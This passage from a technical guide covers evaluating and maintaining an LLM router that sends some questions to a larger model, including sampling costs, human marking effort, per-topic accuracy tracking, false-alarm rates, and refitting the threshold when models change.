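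The extra calls are affordable. The system already calls the large model 35% of the time, so about 130 of the 200 daily pairs need an extra call. At 8.3 cents for an answer with reasoning, these calls add about $11 a day to the roughly $290 spent on the router's ordinary calls.

Marking the answers may cost more. If a person spends two minutes on each pair, 200 pairs take nearly seven hours. To estimate the gain from escalation, they can skip pairs in which both models give the same answer, since both are right or both are wrong. In the example, at most 34% of pairs would need marking. Estimating each model's accuracy still requires marking some of the matching answers, because both models can make the same mistake.

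Running both models is harder when an agent sends emails or changes files. Unless each model can work in its own copy of the environment, the system has to pick one model at random for each sampled task. This requires more tasks, because differences between them no longer cancel out. With accuracies of 70% and 85%, estimating the difference with a margin of error of three points takes about 2,900 tasks instead of about 900.

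### What to track and when to refit

For each topic, an engineer should track the number of questions, the call rate, and both models' accuracy on the random sample. A higher call rate with unchanged accuracy suggests that the scores have shifted and the threshold needs adjusting. If the small model's accuracy falls while the call rate stays the same, the problem is more serious, because the score doesn't detect new errors. If both models become less accurate, escalation may not help, and the system may need documents or a way to decline.

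With 20 topics and a weekly test at the usual 5% level, about one topic a week will trigger a false alarm, appearing to have changed when it hasn't. A second week of data or a larger sample from the flagged topic can settle most of these cases.

The engineer should update the router before switching models, without waiting for an alarm. The first step can be to run the new model on about 900 recent questions from the random sample, which costs roughly $75 for a large model with reasoning and a few cents for a small one. A router that uses text embeddings then needs marks for the new model's answers, and a probe also needs new activations. The threshold needs refitting in either case. If the provider withdraws the old model before this work is finished, the safest stopgap is to send every question to whichever available model scores best on the sample.
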